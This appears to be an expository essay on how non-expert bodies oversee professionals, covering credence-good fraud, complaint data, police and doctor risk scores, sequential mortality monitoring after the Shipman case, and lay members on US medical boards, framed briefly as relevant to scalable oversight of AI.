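# What non-expert oversight bodies can and cannot detect when reviewing experts

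## The problem of overseeing someone who knows more

Many societies let people outside a profession help to police it. Members of the public sit on boards that can take away a doctor's licence, civilians review complaints against police officers, and jurors decide whether to believe a pathologist or an engineer. A lay overseer judges a professional's conduct from outside the profession, while a peer overseer is a fellow member. All lay overseers face the difficulty that the person under review understands the work better than they do. The difficulty is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, where, as Goldman recalls in *Experts* (2001), Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

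The same difficulty now arises with AI. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), a study of markets for expert advice, points out that consumers who rely on a language model for expert knowledge are dealing with an expert they cannot adequately evaluate. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

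### Work that the buyer cannot assess

Economists call services of this sort credence goods, a term Darby and Karni (1973) used in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, compares them with more familiar purchases. Buyers know what petrol is like before they buy it, but they have to inspect clothes first and can judge wine only by drinking it. With a credence good, the buyer may not know the quality even after using it.

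Suppose a car needs a small adjustment, and the mechanic replaces the whole engine. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the customer can see that the car is fixed but cannot tell whether it needed so much work. The expert can therefore cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), or billing for work that never took place (overcharging).

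How a mechanic is tempted to cheat depends on what the customer can check. If the customer pays only when the car runs and cannot see the repair, the mechanic does best to make the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one, since actually fitting an unneeded engine would only add to the costs. Asking for the old parts back prevents this, but the customer still does not know whether the parts needed replacing. The mechanic then gains from doing unnecessary work whenever the expensive repair is more profitable. An outsider's check can therefore shift the cheating to whatever the outsider still cannot judge.

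Medical knowledge seems to protect people from unnecessary treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The comparison is suggestive at best, since doctors' families may differ from others in their health and their willingness to have surgery.

### The peer's knowledge and the outsider's independence

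The obvious remedy is to have people who understand the work check it, but most of them also do that work, so they have colleagues, loyalties and a stake in the profession's reputation. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) argue that US licensing boards, made up mostly of working members of the professions they regulate, discipline too rarely and too leniently, partly because board members identify with the accused. They admit that this bias is hard to prove.

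At the US National Institutes of Health, scientists review other scientists' applications for research money. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers were better informed about the quality of projects in their own area but also more biased about them. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so seeking impartial reviewers might make the decisions worse. *When the Experts Are Biased*, an account of the work in the business school magazine Kellogg Insight, raises the same problem for the regulation of Wall Street.

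Closeness doesn't always make a judge kinder, either. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, reports a 2016 study in which the harshest critiques of scientific work often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. Grant review also differs from discipline, where a severe verdict can end a colleague's career and loyalty may have a stronger influence. Li's result is good evidence that the same reviewers bring both knowledge and bias, but it would be rash to assume that the balance she found between them also holds for a medical board.

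### Four steps, and where a case can stop

Oversight has four steps: noticing a case, investigating it, judging it and acting on the finding. In the US system that Allensworth and Gallagher describe, a case usually begins with a complaint from a patient or client. A consultant from the profession advises whether the complaint describes improper practice, and investigators then collect files and interview witnesses. If the two sides don't reach a settlement that the board accepts, a panel hears the evidence. The sanction may be a reprimand, conditions on practice, a suspension or the loss of the licence. A lay member of the panel therefore sees only the cases that remain after the earlier steps, in which professionals have done much of the sifting.

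A case can stop at any of these steps, and it is hard to tell from outside which one failed. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians...* (AbuDagga, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016) examined a national register of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments. Between 2003 and 2013, the register listed 253 doctors against whom a hospital or similar body had acted for sexual misconduct, or for whom an insurer or other payer had settled a claim about it. For 177 of them (70 per cent), it held no medical board sanction for that misconduct. The boards had access to these reports, so a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation. A payment is not a finding of guilt, though AbuDagga and colleagues regard both kinds of report as strong evidence. The register does not show whether the boards failed to investigate, judged the evidence too weak, or chose to do nothing.

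### Four kinds of wrongdoing

How much a lay overseer's lack of expertise matters depends on what the professional did. Plain misconduct, such as stealing from a client or sexually abusing a patient, takes no training to recognise. Once the facts are known, an independent outsider can judge it with little need for a peer's knowledge. Abuse is harder to recognise when it takes the form of treatment, such as an intimate examination with no medical purpose. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2020), the association of the US boards, says one reason patients stay silent is that they may be unsure whether what happened was unprofessional.

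Anyone can see some bad results, such as a patient's death during a minor operation or a roof collapse. These get an outsider's attention but don't show who was at fault, because a patient can die even when the surgeon was careful, and careless surgery often does no obvious harm.

Technical errors are harder for lay reviewers to detect. Someone who has never prescribed medication cannot tell that a dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. But if the record is accurate, a competent peer can find the mistake in it and explain it to a lay colleague.

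When a professional deliberately hides a technical error or passes off needless work as necessary, even a peer may not detect it, because the record the peer reads is part of the deception. Much of the fraud in credence goods is of this kind. Researchers can measure it only by establishing beforehand what the correct service would be, and *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews several undercover tests that did so. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In undercover visits to garages, more than half the repairs were unnecessary. In one study of taxis, about 45 per cent of drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 per cent charged more than the distance warranted.

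Some of the 50 dentists may have been mistaken. But dentists recommended needless treatment significantly more often when the patient appeared to be of low social and economic status, which is hard to explain as honest error. The problem for oversight is that an ordinary patient would have had the treatment, paid for it, and seen no reason to complain.

### Measuring an overseer

An overseer can miss bad conduct or condemn good conduct, and a single score does not distinguish between these errors. The hit rate is the share of real wrongdoing or error that the overseer identifies. The false alarm rate is the share of sound conduct that the overseer condemns. A board that found against everyone would have a perfect hit rate but would be useless, because it would also condemn all sound conduct.

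Suppose a panel condemns 60 per cent of guilty professionals and 20 per cent of innocent ones, and training then raises the share of the guilty it condemns to 80 per cent. If it still condemns 20 per cent of the innocent, it has gained sensitivity, which here means the ability to tell sound work from flawed work (in medical testing, the word means only the share of real cases detected). If it now condemns 40 per cent of the innocent, it has only gained general scepticism, meaning lower trust in all experts whether or not their work is sound. A study that tested the panel only on guilty professionals would show the same improvement in both cases.

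### Why discipline rates do not measure detection

Suppose that 20 of a profession's 1,000 members offend in a given year, and that patients and colleagues report a tenth of them, or two people. The board finds against 60 per cent of those reported, so it sanctions 1.2 offenders on average. That is 6 per cent of all offenders, and about 19 of the 20 carry on without a sanction.

If the sanction rate doubles to 2.4 per thousand, 40 people may have offended instead of 20, or offending may have stayed the same while people reported a fifth of the offenders instead of a tenth. Better judgement can also double the rate if a board starts from a low enough level, say by going from 30 per cent to 60. It could not do so alone in this example, because a board that found against every reported offender would still sanction only two. Even a flawless board would leave 18 offenders unsanctioned, whereas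 a rise in reporting from a tenth to a half would bring six sanctions from the same imperfect board.

The doubling might also be bad news. Suppose that ten of the 980 innocent members attract complaints as well. If the board used to clear them all and now wrongly condemns 12 per cent of them, it adds 1.2 sanctions a year and catches nobody new. Written out, with N for the number of professionals:

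sanctions = N × p × r × h + N × (1 − p) × c × f

Here p is the share of members who offend, r is the share of offenders whom somebody reports, and h is the board's hit rate; c is the share of innocent members who attract complaints, and f is the board's false alarm rate among them. The published discipline rate is the left-hand side, and many combinations of values on the right would produce it. AbuDagga and colleagues mention that rates of serious discipline differ more than fivefold between US states, and suspect that some boards are much less effective than others. They may well be right, but we can't tell from the rates alone.

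To learn how much wrongdoing there is, one has to look outside the disciplinary system. In *#patientstoo*, Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 2,503 people in Germany. In the survey, 4.5 per cent of women and 1.4 per cent of men reported sexual misconduct by a health professional at some time in their lives. That comes to about two million people, while German crime statistics record fewer than 600 cases a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the survey covers a lifetime and includes harassment and examinations that patients believed were unnecessary. But two million spread over sixty years is still some 33,000 a year, and if only one in ten of those were a crime, the official count would include less than a fifth of the crimes.

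Doctors' own answers suggest the same. Clemens and colleagues cite anonymous surveys in which between 3.3 and 14.5 per cent of physicians reported having committed such misconduct. The US register that AbuDagga and colleagues studied listed 1,039 doctors in about ten years, or roughly one in 800 of a profession of some 850,000. Definitions and periods also differ here, but hardly by enough to explain so large a gap.

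### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An overseer who cannot judge the work may still be able to judge the people who explain it. Goldman asks how a novice, without becoming an expert, could have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He considers five kinds of evidence.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and a novice is also badly placed to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. The novice must therefore judge the arguments indirectly. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. A quick, fluent reply is weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give one without knowing more. Experiments with jurors offer evidence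 on how much such things sway people.

The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman's objection is that numbers mean little unless the experts reached their views with some independence. Suppose expert X accepts a claim H 80 per cent of the time when H is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. X's word then multiplies the odds on H by four. If expert Y agrees, Y's word adds something only when

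P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false)

If expert X's belief in a hypothesis H raises the odds of H from one to four, a disciple who believes whatever X believes leaves them at four, because the disciple would agree whether H was true or false. The odds also stay at four if the second person follows X 40 per cent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Agreement from a fully independent expert as good as X would raise the odds to sixteen. A novice seldom knows which of these kinds of agreement they are seeing.

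Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and professional licences, have much the same weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners believe. These appraisals therefore won't reveal a bias that the whole field shares.

Interests and biases are easier for an outsider to detect. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing about such interests helps when only one of the two experts has something to gain, but often both do. An outsider may also miss a bias shared by an entire discipline.

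Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. Only specialists can now assess a prediction that an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check it. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things has shown real knowledge and can then vouch for others. But laypeople often can't check the record themselves. A juror, for example, cannot go out and look up how often a witness has been right before. Track records are also less informative for credence goods such as car repairs, because the customer may never learn whether all the work was needed. If a mechanic does too little, the customer can tell because the car doesn't run properly, but a mechanic who does unnecessary work still builds up an excellent record because the cars run.

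Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. A 2024 reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, grants that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but questions whether assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better-justified view. Goldman's novice at least hears two experts, while a lay overseer often hears only the professional under review. The overseer then hears no rebuttal unless someone finds, and usually pays, a second expert to give one.

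## How misconduct comes to an overseer's notice

Most oversight bodies learn of misconduct only when somebody tells them. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* (Spittal, Bismark and Studdert, 2019) describes boards that depend mainly on reports from patients, colleagues and employers, investigate some of them and prosecute a small fraction. US licensing boards work similarly. They rely largely on fees from the professionals they license, which leaves little money to look for misconduct themselves.

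### What a complainant has to know and do

Before patients complain, they must realise that something was wrong, feel harmed by it, know that there is a body to complain to, and be willing to see the process through. In Chicago, anyone who wanted the city to investigate a police officer had to sign a sworn statement after being warned that lying in it was a crime. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2018) reports that an investigation took about a year on average and that the complainant could not win any money from it. The city dropped about 55 per cent of allegations because the complainant did not swear to them.

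Each of these conditions leaves a different kind of offence unreported. Needless treatment goes unreported because patients don't recognise it. A patient who does recognise an offence may still not mind it. Michael Lapaglia, a doctor in Tennessee, sold prescriptions for drugs with street value, such as Suboxone and Valium, for $300 in cash. His buyers got what they had paid for and had no reason to tell the medical board. Anyone else harmed by the pills was not his patient and had probably never heard of him. The board suspended his licence after he pleaded guilty to federal crimes, so in his case it was the police and prosecutors who detected the misconduct.

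Clinical concerns made up 42 per cent of the nearly 40,000 Australian complaints that Spittal and colleagues analysed, far more than any other category. But many of the patients who raised them may have noticed only a bad result, which doesn't show who was at fault.

### Negligent injuries and malpractice claims

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often a negligent injury leads to a formal claim. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984. Reviewers read the medical records and judged which patients the treatment had injured and which of those injuries negligence had caused. The researchers then searched statewide malpractice claims data for the same patients. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, that is about 1.5 per cent, with a plausible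 range of zero to 3.2 per cent.

A cruder comparison makes the system look much better. Localio and colleagues estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries that year and 3,570 malpractice claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. But most of the claims in the sample came from patients who, according to the reviewers, had not suffered a negligent injury, so the share of negligently injured patients who sued was lower than the one in eight this ratio suggests.

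Patients injured by negligence were about twelve times as likely to file a claim as the average patient (1.53 per cent against 0.13 per cent), but there were so few of them that other patients still filed most of the claims. An overseer who relies on claims therefore misses nearly all the negligence and spends most of their time on cases where the reviewers would have found none.

The study's reviewers could judge only what was in the records, so they would have missed errors that a doctor had concealed, and the real gap may be wider. But complaining to a board costs much less than suing. Patients with small injuries may find that no lawyer will take their case. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, cite the same research for the finding that only about half of the negligently injured patients who filed a claim received any compensation.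 The 1.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many patients complain to boards, though it is good evidence that most negligence can pass without any formal protest.

### Why colleagues seldom report

Colleagues could fill much of this gap because they see one another's work and can recognise technical errors. Many US states impose an ethical duty on doctors to report dangerous colleagues. Yet Law and Hansen, drawing on a history of the medical boards, write that the profession had largely failed to police itself because doctors kept silent.

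Loyalty explains part of this. Someone who reports a colleague also has to keep working in the same hospital, perhaps alongside the colleague's friends, and may rely on the colleague for referrals. Most doctors have made mistakes and can imagine being reported themselves. Honest doubt also discourages reporting, because one patient who bleeds to death may have been unlucky, and someone who has seen only that case has little evidence to judge by.

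Letting a doctor leave quietly is easier for a hospital than reporting him. Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon in Texas, killed or maimed dozens of patients in spinal operations over fourteen months. Three Dallas hospitals learned what was happening, and each asked him to move on. When a doctor moves like this, each hospital sees only its own few cases, so nobody sees the whole pattern unless a central body puts them together.

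### What many complaints can show together

A single complaint often comes down to one person's word against another's. Twenty complaints from people who have never met are much harder to explain away, even if the overseer couldn't decide any one of them alone. Goldman's warning about experts who copy one another also applies to complainants, because twenty people who complain after reading the same newspaper article add less evidence than twenty who complain independently.

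A few people receive a large share of complaints. In *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (2013), Bismark, Spittal and colleagues studied nearly 19,000 complaints against 11,000 Australian doctors over about a decade. About 3 per cent of the country's doctors accounted for nearly half of the complaints, according to Medical Xpress's *Complaint-prone doctors can be identified before complaints occur* (2013).

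Some of that concentration is luck. If 19,000 complaints fell at random on 100,000 doctors, most doctors would get none, and the 3 per cent with the most complaints would get about a quarter of the total. The actual share, nearly half, is well above that, but a better test is whether people with many complaints go on to do something worse.

Rozema and Schanzenbach ran such a test on the Chicago police. They used civilian allegations from 2002 to 2008 to give each officer a score, and then counted the civil rights lawsuits that named the officer between 2009 and 2014. The force had about 12,000 officers, detectives and sergeants, and the average officer attracted 0.36 civilian allegations a year. This average varied from 0.17 in the quietest police district to 0.62 in the busiest, so a raw count would mostly have shown where people worked. The researchers therefore compared each officer with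 others in the same district in the same half-year, allowing for age and experience. They then reduced the result according to how reliable it was:

score = officer's average excess of allegations × reliability

Reliability ranges from zero to one. An officer with a single bad half-year gets a score near zero, while one with the same excess year after year gets a score that reflects most of that excess.

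For the 80 per cent of officers with the lowest scores, the score had no relation to later lawsuits. Officers with a moderate number of allegations were at no greater risk than those with none. Among the worst 5 per cent, the risk rose steeply. The worst 1 per cent, about 120 officers, had almost five times as many lawsuits that ended in a payment and over four times the total damages. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2019) report the same strong relationship in the published version of the paper. Jason Van Dyke, who shot dead the teenager Laquan McDonald in 2014, had a high score. *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, a research brief from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, puts him in the worst 3 per cent of the force, with more than 20 civilian allegations since 2000.

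Lawsuits are an imperfect but reasonable measure of misconduct here. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually take a share of the winnings, so they prefer cases with serious harm and good evidence. They could not choose cases by looking for officers with long complaint histories, because Chicago kept those histories from the public until late 2015.

Investigators sustained only 2.4 per cent of civilian allegations. The most surprising result is that allegations without a sworn statement, which the city threw out, predicted later lawsuits just as well as sworn ones did. An allegation can be too weak to justify punishing anyone and still be worth keeping, because it may turn out to be part of a pattern. Chicago's contract with the police union provided for the periodic destruction of details from misconduct investigations, which could hide such patterns.

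### Do complaints just measure hard work?

Police unions and some criminologists object that busy officers attract more complaints. An officer who makes many arrests will annoy more people than one who makes few, so a department that disciplines officers for the complaints they receive might punish those who work hardest.

Rozema and Schanzenbach found that when officers changed districts, allegations in the new district followed their earlier scores almost one for one (a coefficient of 0.98). If the scores had only reflected a rough neighbourhood, they should have stopped predicting complaints once the officers left. Officers whose scores put them far above their new colleagues received about 0.8 more allegations every six months after they arrived, when the average was 0.18.

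That accounts for the neighbourhood but not for effort, because a zealous officer would be zealous anywhere. To account for effort, the researchers looked at allegations unrelated to making arrests, such as neglect of duty, insubordination, drunk driving and domestic violence. The 1 per cent of officers with the worst records of civilian allegations had roughly twice the average number of internal allegations and four times the average number of off-duty ones. Hard work can't explain that, though it may still explain some of the difference among ordinary officers.

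An overseer might gain little by acting on the score. Rozema and Schanzenbach estimate that replacing the worst 120 officers with average ones would have saved Chicago over $6 million in payouts between 2009 and 2014. That is about 2 per cent of the total, since the city paid out nearly $50 million a year. An analysis listed in *Academic work citing CPDP*, Invisible Institute's list of research that uses its Chicago police data, similarly concludes that removing the officers whose problems are predictable would do little to reduce complaints overall. Most complaints are about the many officers who have only a few each.

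*Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) found that officers misbehaved less after the city sustained an allegation against them, with no sign that they had simply moved to desk duty or stopped making an effort. Sustaining an allegation therefore seems to do some good by itself, so the best use of a complaint score may be to choose which allegations deserve a proper investigation.

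### Predicting the next complaint against a doctor

Spittal and colleagues built a score for Australian health regulators to predict complaints about practitioners, using only information the regulators already held. They followed 715,415 practitioners in 14 professions between 2011 and 2016. Practitioners with one earlier complaint were 2.6 times as likely to receive a new one as those with none. Those with three were 5.1 times as likely, and those with seven or more were 12 times as likely. Complaints about drug or alcohol use and about dishonesty were especially likely to be followed by further complaints.

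The researchers flagged doctors whose scores were in the top tenth. Of those flagged, 93.1 per cent attracted a further complaint within two years. But they made up only 17.6 per cent of all the doctors who did so, which means an overseer relying on the score would miss more than four-fifths of them. The flags were much less accurate in other professions. Only 8.4 per cent of flagged osteopaths, for example, attracted another complaint.

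These rates measure how well the score predicts complaints, not how well it detects misconduct. Anything patients don't report is missing from both the data used to build the score and the data used to test it, so a doctor who sells prescriptions to satisfied patients would appear safe.

The adjustment for workload was also rough, because Spittal and colleagues had average working hours for each profession, sex and age group, and for each medical specialty, but not for individuals. A surgeon who operates twice as much as other surgeons would therefore still look riskier than the others. Being male or working in certain specialties also raises the score. Obstetricians attracted complaints at sixteen times the rate of the practitioners who take X-rays and scans, but that does not mean they are sixteen times as bad at their jobs. Sex and specialty may help a regulator decide whose file to read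 first, but they are not evidence that a particular obstetrician did anything wrong.

### A running test on death rates

Some records build up whether or not anyone complains, and deaths are the clearest example. A public inquiry confirmed that Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) in the north of England, had murdered 215 of his patients, and thought he had probably murdered 45 more. His victims, mostly older women, could not complain, and he signed many of their death certificates himself. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a woman of 81 with a bad chest who died on her sofa in January 1986, on a day when he was due to visit. The inquiry concluded sixteen years later that he must have killed her. A single death like hers would not have looked odd even to another doctor, but the number of such deaths was far too high.

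A sequential probability ratio test can show when the number of recorded events is too high. It suits records that arrive gradually, because the overseer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to watch. Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, sets out the three choices after each new observation: accept that nothing unusual is going on, reject that idea, or wait for more data.

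For a doctor, the calculation starts with each patient's expected chance of dying in a given period, p, which a statistician estimates from facts such as age and illness. This is the risk adjustment. The statistician also chooses how large an increase to look for. If R is 2, the test looks for a doctor whose patients have twice the expected odds of dying. Every patient then adds a positive or negative amount to the doctor's running total. *Debate*, an article on how to monitor surgeons, gives the amounts:

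if the patient dies: log [R / (1 − p + Rp)]

if the patient survives: log [1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

Each pair of square brackets contains the probability of the outcome if the doctor's patients have R times the normal odds of dying, divided by its probability if they have the normal odds. Adding the natural logarithms of these ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the total measures how strongly the evidence so far favours the first possibility over the second.

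A death adds less to the total if the patient was likely to die anyway. Suppose that R is 2 and a patient has a 5 per cent chance of dying this year. If she dies, the total goes up by 0.64, and if she lives, it goes down by 0.05. For a very frail patient with a 50 per cent chance, a death adds 0.29 and survival subtracts 0.41.

If a doctor has 100 patients like the first one, five die in a normal year and the total falls by 1.4. If ten die, it rises by 2.1.

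The overseer must still decide how high the ratio should go before raising an alarm. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 result that, if the doctor is normal, the chance of the ratio ever exceeding 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. An overseer who will accept a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a normal doctor should therefore wait until the ratio reaches 100, which means a total of 4.6. The doctor who loses ten patients a year instead of five would reach that total early in the third year.

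If the overseer simply keeps adding, good years build up credit. After ten normal years the doctor in the example would have a total of about −14, and could then cause five extra deaths a year for almost seven years before it even climbed back to zero. A variant called the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, prevents this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this patient's amount)

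The chart reacts faster when a good doctor's performance declines, but Wald's limit on the chance of a false alarm no longer holds. A doctor whose performance is normal will set off the alarm if monitoring continues long enough.

### When the test would have flagged Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the method to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on where the data came from and whom he was compared with. The police arrested him in 1998, so the later alarm would have been almost useless.

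People usually remember the earlier date. The woman who died on her sofa a few weeks later was the 65th victim on the inquiry's list, so even an alarm on that date would have come after dozens of deaths, though before most of the murders.

At the time, nobody could have detected Shipman's murders from death rates because, as Spiegelhalter and Best point out, no one had ever compiled the rates for individual GPs. A 2001 review compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local GPs. It estimated excess deaths of 175 women and 49 men over 64, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that the inquiry confirmed a year later.

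Spiegelhalter and colleagues also tested the method on heart operations on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where the death rate was unusually high. It could have raised an alarm there once surgeons published a national register of cardiac operations for 1991. Before that, an outsider could have counted the deaths in Bristol but would have had little to compare them with. The same test on a team of heart surgeons in London showed no significant departure from the expected results.

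### Too many alarms

A test that would have caught Shipman must also flag few innocent doctors to be useful. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs. If each innocent GP has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged, the test will flag about 270 of them. Even if three GPs were murderers and the test caught them all, about 99 per cent of those flagged would be innocent.

To expect no more than one false alarm among 27,000 doctors, the overseer would have to raise the threshold from 4.6 to 10.2. The doctor with five extra deaths a year would then go unnoticed for about five years instead of a little over two, and about 14 more patients would die.

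The Shipman Inquiry asked Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London to test a monitoring system. They linked official death records from 1993 to 1999 with lists of GPs' patients and applied a CUSUM chart to 1,009 doctors. Twelve doctors set off the alarm, including Shipman. If GPs across the country had set off alarms at the same rate as the 1,008 doctors other than Shipman, there would have been about 300 alarms.

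The 11 other alarms were not mainly due to chance. Even after allowing for patients' ages, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs, and the data contained very little about how ill the patients were. Aylin and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but not by enough. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) reports their warning that the data would have to improve before GP monitoring could work.

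Five of the 11 doctors worked in West Sussex, and *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) shows what it takes to clear a doctor. It confirmed that their patients' death rates were high, between 1.45 and 2.39 times the rates expected for patients of the same ages and sexes. More than a third of the deaths had occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. The doctors with the largest share of nursing-home deaths also had the highest death rates, although five doctors are too few to prove much.

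Two experienced GPs then read the notes of 153 patients who had died. They found no evidence of poor care, but in 39 cases the notes contained too little information for either GP to have felt confident signing the death certificate. Billett and colleagues concluded that the nursing homes were the most likely explanation, though they admitted that care in such homes can be poor. The whole exercise was slow and expensive, and it covered only one year for each doctor.

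A lay overseer could have seen from the chart that these five doctors stood out. Public health specialists and two GPs had to investigate why, and even they could not tell much from the sparse notes. An alarm like this narrows down where to look, but the overseer still needs a peer's knowledge to interpret it.

English hospitals have had a system that divides the work this way. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes CUSUM charts that covered 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures in about 135 hospital trusts. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates the hospitals, received a copy of every alert. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* explains that the Commission could then ask the trust to investigate, and that a panel of clinicians and analysts reviewed the trust's answer. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous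 monitoring*, a study of births, recommends first checking the data for mistakes.

### Hiding from the statistics

Shipman didn't know that anyone might count his patients' deaths, but a doctor who does know can avoid setting off an alarm in several ways. The simplest is to change jobs before the total gets too high, since a new employer may start the count again from zero.

A doctor's excess deaths can also go undetected when the doctor works in a group. In Britain, patients now register with a practice rather than with an individual doctor. Suppose the doctor with five extra deaths a year joins six normal colleagues who each have the same number of patients. The practice expects 35 deaths a year and has 40. If the chart is still set to detect a doubling of the death rate (R = 2), the practice's running total falls each year and the alarm never sounds. Looking for a smaller increase helps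 a little, but with R at 1.15 the total would take about thirteen years to reach the alarm threshold of 4.6. Shipman worked in a group practice until he set up on his own in 1992, and the inquiry found that he had killed many patients there.

Honest doctors may also change what they do when they are watched. They can improve their figures by turning away nursing-home residents, which would leave the frailest patients with fewer doctors to choose from. They can also record their patients as sicker than they are, which raises p, so a death adds less to the total. To prevent that, the overseer would need someone else to check how ill the patients were.

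## Lay members on medical boards and tribunals

When complaints or statistical alarms draw attention to a doctor, somebody has to decide whether the doctor did anything wrong and what should happen next. In the United States, other doctors make most of those decisions. Britain had a similar system until scandals such as the Shipman murders discredited it. Britain's most serious cases now go to tribunals where non-doctors usually outnumber doctors.

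### Where doctors decide in a US case

US medical boards are state agencies, but doctors hold most of the seats on nearly all of them. Allensworth and Gallagher describe how much other doctors shape a case before the board votes on it. A consultant gives a first opinion, and after the investigation, a consultant or a panel made up mostly of doctors decides whether to go ahead. The board's lawyer may then send a private warning letter, which ends the matter without the public finding out. Private measures of this kind outnumber public sanctions by about eight to one.

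If the lawyer brings a formal charge and the two sides settle, the board members who approve the settlement read an account of the facts that the accused doctor helped to word. If the case goes to a hearing instead, an administrative judge in some states hears the evidence and proposes a decision, but the board makes the final one. In most states, the board or a few of its members conduct the hearing and decide the case themselves. The doctor can appeal to a court, which may cancel a sanction that is too severe but cannot increase one that is too lenient.

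Lay members vote on settlements and at hearings, by which time it may be too late to ask for better evidence. In 2019 a Tennessee panel decided whether Michael Lapaglia, the doctor who had sold prescriptions for cash, could practise again. Two of its three members were practising doctors. The doctor who led the discussion was on his second day in the job and had received two hours of orientation. Nobody had given him the rules he was supposed to apply. The members had copies of Lapaglia's two criminal judgments but did not appear to read them.

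The members also never heard about Lapaglia's record elsewhere. His supervisors in North Carolina had accused him of an inappropriate relationship with a 16-year-old hospital patient. A federal appeals court had found that he violated the constitution by searching a suspect whom he had paralysed with drugs to help the police. Both the accusation and the ruling were public. The doctor leading the discussion said he had seen a man with a good heart, and the board gave Lapaglia his licence back.

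The panel needed somebody to search another state's disciplinary records and to question what Lapaglia told it. Anyone can search those records, so medical knowledge would not have prevented this mistake.

### Do more lay members mean more discipline?

Law and Hansen tested whether boards with more lay members are stricter, using records of 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. There are more boards than states because 14 states have a separate board for osteopathic doctors, who hold a different medical degree. The boards took about seven disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors.

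Simply comparing one board with another could mislead. A state whose voters distrust doctors might appoint more lay members and also discipline more doctors, even if the lay members made no difference. Law and Hansen therefore used a fixed-effects design, which compares each board with itself at other times:

actions per 1,000 doctors = board's usual level + national level that year + β × lay share + effects of other features + chance

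The lay share is the proportion of members who are not physicians, and β is the number of extra actions per 1,000 doctors if that share rose from zero to one. The other features include the board's size, its staff and funding, and political and economic conditions in the state. Only boards whose lay share changed provide evidence about β, because the effect of a constant share cannot be separated from the board's usual rate of actions.

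The estimate of β was 4.96, with a standard error of 5.56. By this estimate, a board of ten that replaced one doctor with a lay member would take about 0.5 more actions per 1,000 doctors, an increase of 7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 per cent fewer actions to 22 per cent more. The effect was not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a useful one.

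Independence from state government seemed to matter more. Boards that gained the power to decide cases without consulting another state agency took 1.66 more actions per 1,000 doctors, or 23.5 per cent of the average. Each additional full-time employee per 1,000 doctors brought 0.28 more actions, and each additional board member per 1,000 doctors brought 1.14 more. The estimates for independence and staff were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. The evidence for board size was much stronger.

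Law and Hansen tested two theories about why regulators are lenient. If boards are lenient because they side with doctors, closer supervision by politicians and the public should make them stricter. But if politicians themselves want weak enforcement, perhaps because medical associations contribute to their campaigns, boards should become stricter when politicians supervise them less. The results fit the second theory somewhat better. The effect of staff is easier to explain, since a board without investigators has little evidence to act on, whoever its members are.

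As a check, the researchers tested whether each board's current features were related to its earlier discipline rates. They found no relationship, which makes it less likely that a longer trend was changing both the boards and their discipline rates.

### Why other studies disagree

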